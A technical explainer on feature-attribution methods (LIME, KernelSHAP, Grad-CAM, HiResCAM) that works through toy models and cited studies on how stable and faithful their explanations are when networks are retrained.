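Kernel width can also erase a feature. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, studied a variant that measures distance by the features' actual values. They applied it to f = 10·x1 − 10·x2. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two weights are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 was zero. This failure does not occur in default tabular LIME, where the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model. For non-linear models, changing the width can still change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the tabular default satisfactory, but Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied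 with the default for text.

### LIME on models A, B and C

For the person with x1 = x2 = 1, both features are in the top quartile. If the features are Gaussian, the top bin's average is about 1.84 higher than the average of the other bins, and LIME's coefficients are the models' weights multiplied by this difference. Without binning, the coefficients equal the weights.

| Model | Default LIME (x1, x2) | LIME without binning (x1, x2) |
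|---|---|---|
| A: 2·x1 | (3.7, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B: 2·x2 | (0, 3.7) | (0, 2) |
| C: x1 + x2 | (1.8, 1.8) | (1, 1) |

LIME ranks x1 first for A and x2 first for B, as marginal SHAP does. LIME samples each feature independently, so the correlation between the features does not enter the calculation. One copy in 16 pairs a top-quartile x1 with a bottom-quartile x2. Marginal SHAP also runs the models on unrealistic inputs of this kind.

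Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that if two models' outputs are close everywhere within the range of the bins, their LIME coefficients are close too. A and B do not meet this condition because their outputs differ widely on such unrealistic inputs.

LIME's bins can produce a ranking that isn't in the model. For example, a person might have x1 = 0.60 and x2 = 0.75, an ordinary difference at this correlation. The top quartile starts at 0.67, so only x2 is in it. For model C, which weights both features equally, default LIME gives x1 about 0.4 and x2 about 1.8.

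### How KernelSHAP differs

Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP from LIME. They kept the weighted squared error, dropped the penalty and replaced the kernel with the one that yields Shapley values. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that share more features with the original, whereas KernelSHAP's gives equally large weights to copies that share nearly all features and copies that share very few. KernelSHAP also uses the features' actual values instead of bins.

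LIME's coefficients therefore need not satisfy efficiency. For models A and B, the default coefficients add up to 3.7, although the prediction is only 2 above average. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if a shape is fully visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers p patches, LIME gives each of them about 1/2^(p−1). With four patches, the coefficients are about 1/8 each and add up to about 1/2, whereas Shapley values computed with the same painted-over patches would be 1/4 each and add up to 1.

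LIME with a wide kernel gives every combination of the other patches equal weight when averaging a patch's effect, whereas Shapley values give each size of combination equal total weight.

### Sampling noise and two repairs

LIME's explainer noise arises in the first step, when the program draws the copies. Feature selection can amplify it, because a small change in the sample may decide which of two similar features the lasso picks. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same random forest's prediction for one case from a breast-cancer data set, and only three features ranked in the top five every time.

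S-LIME uses a statistical test to choose the number of copies. At each step, the lasso adds the feature most correlated with the part of the output that the linear model does not yet reproduce. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether their order would stay the same in a fresh sample. If the gap between them is too small, it draws more copies and starts again. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio of the required test score to the current one. If the test requires a score of 1.64 and 1,000 copies give 0.82, S-LIME needs about 4,000 copies. With a limit of 10,000 copies, 20 runs on a breast-cancer case selected the same first four features. The fifth still varied between two features with nearly equal local effects.

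Zafar and Khan (2019) removed the random copies in *DLIME*, a deterministic version of LIME. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster containing the training case nearest to the input, and fits the linear model to the real cases in that cluster. Ten runs gave identical explanations. Using real cases also avoids unrealistic combinations of features, but the neighbourhood can be very large. The procedure divided each of their three medical data sets into only two clusters. DLIME also needs access to training data, which ordinary LIME can do without.

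S-LIME and DLIME both leave the trained model fixed. Drawing on *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhou and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in LIME: sampling, the choice of settings, and variability in the model itself. S-LIME addresses only sampling. It would put x1 first in every run on model A and x2 first in every run on model B. DLIME would do the same, since a regression on real cases recovers both formulas unless the two features are identical. For model C at x1 = x2 = 1, the features tie, so S-LIME would keep drawing perturbed copies up to its limit and then return an order that depends on chance.

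To compare LIME explanations before and after retraining without sampling noise, one can give both models the same perturbed copies of the input. Patel did this by reusing LIME's seed when comparing different codings of a feature. If the bins and kernel width are also fixed, any remaining difference in the coefficients comes from the models.

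## What Grad-CAM computes, and how its heat maps differ between trained networks

Grad-CAM explains an image classifier with a heat map that marks the parts of a picture that raised the score of a chosen class. KernelSHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs. Grad-CAM also uses values from inside the network, so two networks that return the same output for every picture can get different heat maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition.

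### From feature maps to a heat map

A convolutional layer slides small filters over a picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. One filter may respond to vertical edges and another to patches of fur. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so later channels respond to larger and more complex patterns. The grids usually shrink in later layers. In ResNet50, a widely used network, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells. A final step then turns these channels into a score for each class.

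Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to complex patterns but still have a spatial layout. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of channel k at row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a channel, and s the score of the chosen class. The method has five steps:

1. For every cell, compute the gradient ∂s/∂A_k(i, j), which is the change in the score per unit of change in that cell.
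2. Average the gradients over each channel to get its weight, α(k) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j).
3. At each position, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the heat map

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) · A_k(i, j)),

where the sum runs over the channels. Nothing in this calculation is random. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, ran Grad-CAM twice on the same network and picture and got identical maps, whereas two runs of KernelSHAP differed slightly. Differences between the Grad-CAM maps of two networks therefore contain no explainer noise.

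In a small example, a network's last layer has two channels of 2 by 2 cells. Channel one responds to a dog's head and channel two to its tail. For one photograph, channel one is 4 at the top left, channel two is 4 at the bottom right, and all other cells are 0, so each channel averages 1. The score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the two averages.

| Weights of the two averages | Score | Map at top left | Map at bottom right |
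|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, −1) | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, raising any cell of channel one by 1 raises its average by ¼ and the score by 2 · ¼ = ½. So α(1) is ½, and the map's value at the top left is ½ · 4 = 2. The same calculation for channel two gives ¼ · 4 = 1. In the last row, the value at the bottom right would be −1, but step 4 sets it to zero, so the map doesn't show that the tail lowered the score.

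The first two networks are the image counterpart of models A and B. If most photographs of dogs show both the head and the tail, the two channels rise and fall together, and both sets of weights predict about equally well. The networks give this photograph the same score, but one heat map is strongest at the head and the other at the tail. The maps reflect a real difference in behaviour, because the scores would be 2 and 1 if something hid the tail.

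Before step 4, the values in each map add up to the score of 3. This holds whenever the score is a weighted sum of channel averages, apart from any constant that the network adds. SHAP's efficiency property is similar, but it divides up the score's difference from an average rather than the score itself. In such networks the gradient is also the same at every cell of a channel, so the averaging in step 2 loses no information. If the network has further layers after the last convolution, the gradient can vary from cell to cell. Grad-CAM discards that variation, but a later method called HiResCAM keeps it.

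### The same function with a different heat map

Suppose we add one more convolutional layer to the first network. The new layer moves every value one cell to the right, and values that leave the grid on the right re-enter on the left. A filter with a single 1 beside its centre does this if the borders wrap around. The shift doesn't change the average of any channel, so the network computes the same score as before for each picture.

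The heat map does change. The 4 in channel one has moved from the top left to the top right, and the 4 in channel two has moved from the bottom right to the bottom left. Grad-CAM applied to the new last layer gives 2 at the top right and 1 at the bottom left. The places that show the head and the tail now get zero.

With a fixed background sample, exact marginal SHAP gives both networks the same attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made this property an axiom, implementation invariance, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A method satisfies it if it always gives identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, which are networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, however different they are inside. Integrated Gradients, the method the paper introduces, satisfies the axiom because it adds up the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel along a path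 from a reference picture to the actual one, and those gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

Grad-CAM fails the axiom because it uses gradients with respect to an internal layer. Some internal differences between networks still don't affect it. Reordering the channels leaves the sum in step 3 unchanged, and doubling a channel's values while halving its weight has no net effect. But Grad-CAM relies on each cell of the last layer representing the part of the picture beneath it, which training does not enforce. Real networks usually fill the borders with zeros instead of wrapping around, and there is no reason to expect training to produce an exact shift. A milder form of the problem is plausible, though, because a cell in a late layer can respond to pixels far outside the square it covers on the heat map.

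Two retrained networks may get different Grad-CAM maps because they respond to different parts of the picture, or only because they arrange the same information differently inside. The maps alone don't show which. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) avoided much of this ambiguity by using SHAP and Integrated Gradients, instead of Grad-CAM, to compare retrained networks.

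They trained each architecture repeatedly on the same data and changed only the seed, the order of the training pictures or the dropout rate. Then they trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell from an explanation which of two networks it came from. Their consistency score is

C = 1 − average of 2 · |accuracy − 0.5|,

where the average runs over pairs of networks. If the classifier can only guess, its accuracy is 0.5 and C is 1. If it is always right, C is 0.

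For DenseNet-121 networks trained to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. These scores correspond to a classifier identifying the right network about 83 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. The networks' own accuracy varied little, with a mean of 75.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, consistency was 0.07 with SHAP and 0 with Integrated Gradients. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, scored 0.94 on the same digits with SHAP. This higher score is expected because training a support vector machine means solving a problem with essentially one best solution.

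Because Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, its low scores mean that the retrained networks computed different functions, but the scores don't measure how large the differences were. Suppose one network always gives a certain pixel an attribution of 0.40 and another always gives it 0.41. A classifier could separate the two networks' attributions perfectly, and C would be 0, even if both networks ranked all the pixels in the same order. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure to detect small changes, and theirs detects even changes too small to matter to most readers of a heat map.

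They also compared the internal layers of digit networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were very similar, but the convolutional layers, which Grad-CAM uses, had little in common.

### How similar are two heat maps?

Studies of Grad-CAM mostly use three measures of similarity. The first is the ordinary pixel-by-pixel correlation between two maps. The second, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. The third uses only the hottest pixels of each map, and divides the number found in both maps by the number found in either. If each map has 500 such pixels and they share 100, the overlap is 100/900, or 0.11.

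Ye and Farnia (2024) found in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and compared the networks' maps for the same test pictures. They also compared two published ResNet50 networks trained with different recipes.

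| Method | What differed in training | SSIM | Overlap of top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of each pixel | data | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | data | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | data | 0.872 | 0.110 |
| Grad-CAM | recipe | 0.729 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM is far more stable than the methods that score single pixels when measured by SSIM, but only slightly more stable when measured by overlap. Two networks share only about 100 of their 500 hottest pixels. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the block-like patterns of Grad-CAM maps. Cell size probably explains the low overlap. Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), so the 500 hottest pixels usually lie around a single peak. If the peak moves to the next cell, the overlap can drop to almost nothing while the map as a whole looks much the same. The maps are therefore fairly stable in showing roughly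 where a network looked, but not in showing which spot mattered most.

These two networks learned from different photographs, which is a bigger change than a new seed. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues define a test with a much smaller change: remove one picture from the training data, retrain, and check whether the explanation of that picture stays similar. Running this test directly requires training a new network for every picture removed. Ye and Farnia considered that too much computation and used the two halves instead.

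They also tested smoothing, which averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of a picture. It raised Grad-CAM's overlap from 0.110 to 0.158 but lowered its SSIM from 0.872 to 0.846. For plain gradients, they proved an upper limit on how much the smoothed map depends on the training data, and this limit falls as the noise increases. The upper limit on the smoothed map's distance from the original map rises in proportion to the noise. A smoother map can therefore be more stable partly because it describes the particular network less exactly.

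### Retraining on medical images

Doctors and medical researchers use heat maps to check whether a network has used the diseased area of an image. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the X-rays. To test repeatability, they compared heat maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks. To test reproducibility, they compared heat maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM) and treated 0.5 as the lowest acceptable value.

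Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 in both comparisons on the pneumothorax X-rays and above 0.5 in both on the pneumonia X-rays. The 0.5 threshold is the midpoint of the scale. The similarity between maps of unrelated X-rays would have been a better threshold, since smooth maps can resemble each other by accident. Arun and colleagues calculated that similarity but used it only for a different test. Each repeatability score also comes from a single pair of networks, so part of the difference between the two diseases could be chance. An earlier short paper from the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), compared maps by rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM's were the most similar across architectures.

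For comparison, the researchers also trained networks to mark the diseased area directly. Two such networks for pneumothorax agreed almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.976, and two for pneumonia reached 0.802. This is probably because their training data include the correct area for each picture, so both networks are trained to mark the same area. A classifier's training data contain only the diagnosis, so its training doesn't favor any particular heat map as long as the diagnosis is right.

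Young and colleagues trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in photographs of skin. They then compared three networks with the same AUC of 85 per cent, meaning that each would score a random melanoma above a random mole 85 per cent of the time. The three networks' heat maps differed by about 20 per cent in SSIM on average, both for Grad-CAM and for KernelSHAP. The networks had different training samples and settings as well as different random starts, so the random start was only one of the causes.

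In one of their examples, one network recognised a melanoma with 99.9 per cent confidence, while another called the same melanoma a mole with 99.6 per cent confidence. The heat maps suggest that the second network had relied on the dark corners of the photograph, which have nothing to do with the disease. A method that gave both networks the same map would have hidden this error.

### Retraining only the last layers

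Grad-CAM heat maps were most stable in an experiment that kept most of the network fixed. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They took six networks that other researchers had already trained and froze all their convolutional layers. They then trained a small new network, the head, on top of each one, repeating this ten times with different seeds and data splits.

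| Network | Correlation between maps | Overlap of top 5 per cent of pixels | Correlation between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The Grad-CAM formula helps to explain these numbers. Freezing the layers fixes the feature maps A_k, so only the weights α(k) could differ between seeds, apart from some channels that the researchers removed separately for each head before drawing the maps. If most channels respond to the same place, such as the main object in the picture, almost any set of positive weights produces much the same map. In the worked example, the two channels respond in opposite corners, so the map depends much more on the weights.

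Even so, two of the six networks were much less stable. DenseNet161's maps had an overlap of 0.41, which means that two maps share a little under 60 per cent of their hottest pixels. Yet the network's predictions agreed better across seeds than those of the VGG networks, whose maps hardly changed. Checking that retrained networks make similar predictions is therefore a poor way to predict whether their heat maps will agree.

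Agreement between different architectures was generally weak, even among those that predicted the ratings about equally well. Grad-CAM's dependence on internal layers cannot fully explain this, because Re Depaolini and Hasson also found weak agreement with a method that uses only the networks' outputs. They covered small squares of each picture and recorded how the prediction changed. For most pairs of architectures, the resulting maps had an average correlation near zero. The researchers warn that these maps are much less smooth than Grad-CAM's, which may lower the correlations. For some pictures, the architectures did agree well.

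The VGG networks also show that a stable heat map doesn't mean the model is good. Every retrained VGG head gave nearly the same map, but their predictions of authenticity mostly tracked the technical quality of a picture. Once the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was close to zero.

None of these Grad-CAM studies trained a network from scratch several times with only the seed changed. Most started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the retrained versions shared much of their training, which probably made their maps more alike. Ye and Farnia changed the data or the training recipe, which probably made the maps less alike. The effect of the seed alone on Grad-CAM likely falls between these results.

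### Why regions are a better unit than pixels

In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour. They are therefore collinear, and their rankings can reverse in the same way as those of tumour perimeter and tumour area, but with tens of thousands of features instead of two.

Suppose that x1 and x2 in models A, B and C are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and that each model also adds 1.5·x3 for a pixel elsewhere in the picture. If all three pixels have the value 1 and an average of 0, the marginal SHAP values are:

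| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 | Region containing x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2·x1 + 1.5·x3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B: 2·x2 + 1.5·x3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C: x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The pixels rank differently in each model, and in model C the distant pixel x3 comes first. But the attributions of x1 and x2 add up to 2 in every model, and their region always ranks above x3. Retraining can move weight between these two neighbours without changing their total.

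Experiments support this. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024), Gong, Zhang and colleagues computed gradients for superpixels, the patches of similar colour that LIME also uses. The maps of two separately trained networks were considerably more similar for superpixels than for single pixels. In the chest X-ray study, the most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions. Its SSIM between two InceptionV3 networks was 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. Some of that similarity may not depend on what the networks learned, because XRAI's maps stayed fairly similar even when Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. Grad-CAM's maps did not, either in their test or in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

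Grad-CAM already works with regions, since each cell of its grid covers many pixels. Regions can still be collinear. A photograph that shows a dog's head usually shows its body, and a face with a left eye nearly always has a right one. Merging neighbouring pixels doesn't remove this collinearity, and merging ever larger areas eventually produces a map that is perfectly stable but doesn't show location.

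### Evidence that regional patterns survive retraining

The best evidence for stability comes from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). Its method, OSCAR, tests whether a network has learned a shortcut, such as judging hair colour by a person's gender. OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions, averages the Grad-CAM values within each region, and ranks the regions of each picture. A network's profile is the median rank of each region over the test set. The pictures must be roughly aligned, as cropped faces are, so that a region shows the same part of the face each time.

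In the main experiment, Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs of celebrities. All but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. They trained a second network to recognise gender, and a third to recognise blond hair from more balanced data. OSCAR measures how similarly the first two networks rank the regions of an image, after controlling for the third network's ranking. This partial correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, which suggests that the first network used signs of gender to recognise blond hair.

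The researchers then retrained all three networks with several seeds. For both architectures, the partial correlation changed little, as did the simple correlation between the hair and gender networks. A third measure was somewhat less stable. The partial correlation fell from strongly positive to negative as the researchers added more blond men and dark-haired women to the training data, so its stability across seeds doesn't mean it is insensitive to changes in the networks.

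This result is weaker evidence about individual heat maps. The profiles summarise 1,000 test pictures, so a change that affects only some of them can disappear in the median. A correlation between two networks can also stay the same while both profiles change. For example, the hair and gender networks could both rank the mouth first with one seed and the chin first with another, and their correlation could be high each time. The networks also started from ImageNet weights, and the stability depended on the architecture. When Achara and colleagues repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation, a different attribution method, the results were more stable than with Grad-CAM for VGG16 but less stable for MobileNetV3-Large.

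## Faithfulness: agreement with what?

Researchers use "faithful" for three different claims about an explanation:

- It is faithful to the scores if its ranking follows the attributions that the method computed for this model.
- It is faithful to the model if the attributions describe how the model behaves.
- It is faithful to the data if they describe how the features relate to the outcome, in the data or in the world.

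Caraker and colleagues use the first meaning. They define a ranking as faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution. Sorting the attributions therefore always produces a faithful ranking, even if the attributions are random numbers. Their impossibility theorem doesn't require a stronger form of faithfulness.

Model A shows how the three claims come apart. Its formula is 2·x1, the true outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise, and the two features have a correlation of 0.99. For the person with x1 = x2 = 1, four explanations compare as follows:

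| Explanation of model A | Faithful to the scores | Faithful to the model | Faithful to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP: (2, 0), x1 first | yes | yes | no, x2 matters as much |
| Conditional SHAP: (1.01, 0.99), x1 first | yes | no, A ignores x2 | nearly |
| Random scores: (0.3, 0.8), x2 first | yes | no | no |
| A tie, reported despite scores of (2, 0) | no | no | yes |

When retraining reverses a ranking, as with A and B, each order can be faithful to its own model, but at most one can be faithful to the data, and in this case neither is.

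Most of the dispute over SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM is about how faithful they are to the model's behavior. But that behavior has many aspects, and a method can capture one well and another badly.

### Which way will the output move?

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Suppose that income is the only feature, that her standardised income is 0, and that the background sample consists of two people, at −1 and 1. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the values shown:

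| Income | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of first model | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Output of second model | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Both models return 0 for the applicant and average −1 over the background sample. By the efficiency property, the attributions must sum to the difference, so income, the only feature, gets an attribution of 1 in both models. But a slightly higher income raises her score in the first model and lowers it in the second.

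*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from any method that satisfies efficiency and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to show how a model's output varies with a feature near the input. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide between two types of variation, such as rising and falling. For any decision rule, let p be the lowest probability, over all models of the first type, that the rule identifies the type correctly, and let q be the same for the second type. Then p + q ≤ 1, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches with p = q = ½.

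The theorem assumes that the background sample includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. For model A, dividing the marginal SHAP value of x1 by x1's distance from the mean recovers the coefficient exactly. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the theorem as showing that efficiency and linearity cannot coexist, though SHAP has both.

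Because p and q are worst cases, the theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with certain background samples, the attribution and the slope had different signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

They then trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight data sets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all the methods performed close to chance on images. The LIME version tested sampled only near the input and used no bins,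 so its results may not apply to the default settings.

The test of direction also relied on a crude reading of SHAP, in which a larger attribution is a sign that raising the feature would help. This reading fails even for model A, where the attribution at x1 = −1 is −2 although raising x1 raises the output. The experiment tested only this reading, though it did so on real networks. The theorem applies to every way of reading the attributions, but it describes only the worst case.

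For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on changed inputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to detect such an effect with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. Explaining a single prediction with KernelSHAP can take more evaluations than that.

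### A feature that fixes the output but scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva found classifiers for which exact SHAP values rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above one that determines it. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a small example with a numerical output and two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
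|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and changing x2 has no effect as long as x1 stays at 1. Yet the SHAP value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 0.25.

The attribution to x1 is zero because two effects cancel. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, but learning it after x2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. For x2, learning it first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, so its attribution is the average, 0.25.

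Létoffé and colleagues call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output the same, within a chosen tolerance, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. The only such set here is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant. (They set the tolerance at 0.5, but the example needs a smaller one, because the output changes by exactly 0.5 between the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1).)

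To fix this, they keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for {x1} and for both features together, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. They prove that with this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

Computing the repaired scores that carry this guarantee is NP-hard, even for some classes of model whose ordinary SHAP values take only polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a faster approximation, sSHAP, which runs the usual SHAP software on a substitute model that returns 1 if the original output would stay the same and 0 if it would change. They tested it on six small decision trees already known to cause problems for SHAP. SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. But sSHAP lacks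 the guarantee, because ordinary SHAP can also mislead for models that return only 0 or 1.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct in this example. It divides the 0.25 by which the output exceeds the average, and x2 gets credit because it affects the output whenever x1 is 0. The repaired scores describe what holds the output at 1. An applicant who wants to know what is keeping her application rejected needs the repaired scores.

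The repair does not improve stability. At x1 = x2 = 1, holding x1 fixed is enough to determine model A's output, and holding x2 fixed is enough to determine model B's. The repaired scores are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the ranking still reverses between the two models.

### Heat maps that mark unused places

Grad-CAM can highlight part of a picture that had no effect on the score. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace the problem to the step that averages the gradients over each channel.

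Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one channel of 2 by 2 cells, with the value 4 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The final layer multiplies the top-left cell by a weight of 1 and the other three by 0, then adds the results. The score is 4, all of it from the top left. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to ¼ and multiplies the whole channel by that average, so the heat map shows 1 at both the top left and the bottom right. If the bottom-right weight were −0.5, that cell would lower the score, but the map would still mark both corners equally.

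HiResCAM leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)).

In the example, this gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. Draelos and Carin prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, each sum is exactly what that position adds to the score. If the network averages each channel before the final layer, as ResNet50 does, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs, Grad-CAM often marked larger and rounder areas than HiResCAM.

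The guarantee applies to cells of the last layer, not to pixels. In the network with the added layer that shifts everything one cell to the right, HiResCAM would mark the same wrong corners as Grad-CAM.

An earlier and much easier test checks only whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and trained networks on randomly labelled data. According to Draelos and Carin's summary, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods that draw sharp outlines of objects, still produced convincing maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Nie and colleagues argued that Guided Backpropagation failed because it partly reconstructs the input picture, so its maps look sensible whatever the network has learned.

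Grad-CAM passes this test because its maps change when the model's weights change. Draelos and Carin later showed that the maps can still highlight places the model did not use.

### Testing without a right answer

The models in these examples are all small enough to work out the correct answer by hand, but nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), a critique of current tests, describes this as a paradox, because judging an explanation requires knowledge of the model's behaviour, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

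The usual substitute is a deletion test, in which the evaluator alters or removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how much the output changes. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran tests of this type on models that predict house prices and wine quality. They kept the models with an error within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 of 85 candidates for houses and 27 of 85 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount.

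| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature moved the output no more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attribution and change in output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Random attributions would have a correlation of about 0, so SHAP and LIME attributions both contain information about these models. They contain much less for the wine data, whose eleven chemical measurements are correlated.

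Another of their tests, which bears directly on retraining, compares two models with different top features. One would expect each model to respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. SHAP did not meet this expectation in 76 per cent of these cases for houses and 66 per cent for wine, close to the rate for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many differences between explanations come from the explainer rather than the models. The test and SHAP may also measure different things, since the test makes one small change near the input, whereas SHAP compares the input with the whole background sample. Two models can respond alike to the small change and still differ elsewhere.

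Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that deletion tests are partly circular. With a suitable choice of how to change the features, the test reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly, so that method gets a perfect score.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a network may misclassify a photograph with half its pixels painted grey, whichever pixels those are. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture in the data set and trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation has supposedly found the important pixels. By this measure, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

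Cai and colleagues argue that the measure is at fault, because a retrained model can use information that the original model ignored. For Model A, a correct explanation ranks x1 as most important. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 instead, and the error stays at 1.02. If we remove x2, as a wrong explanation would suggest, the error is also 1.02. ROAR therefore gives both explanations the same score, as if neither had found anything important.

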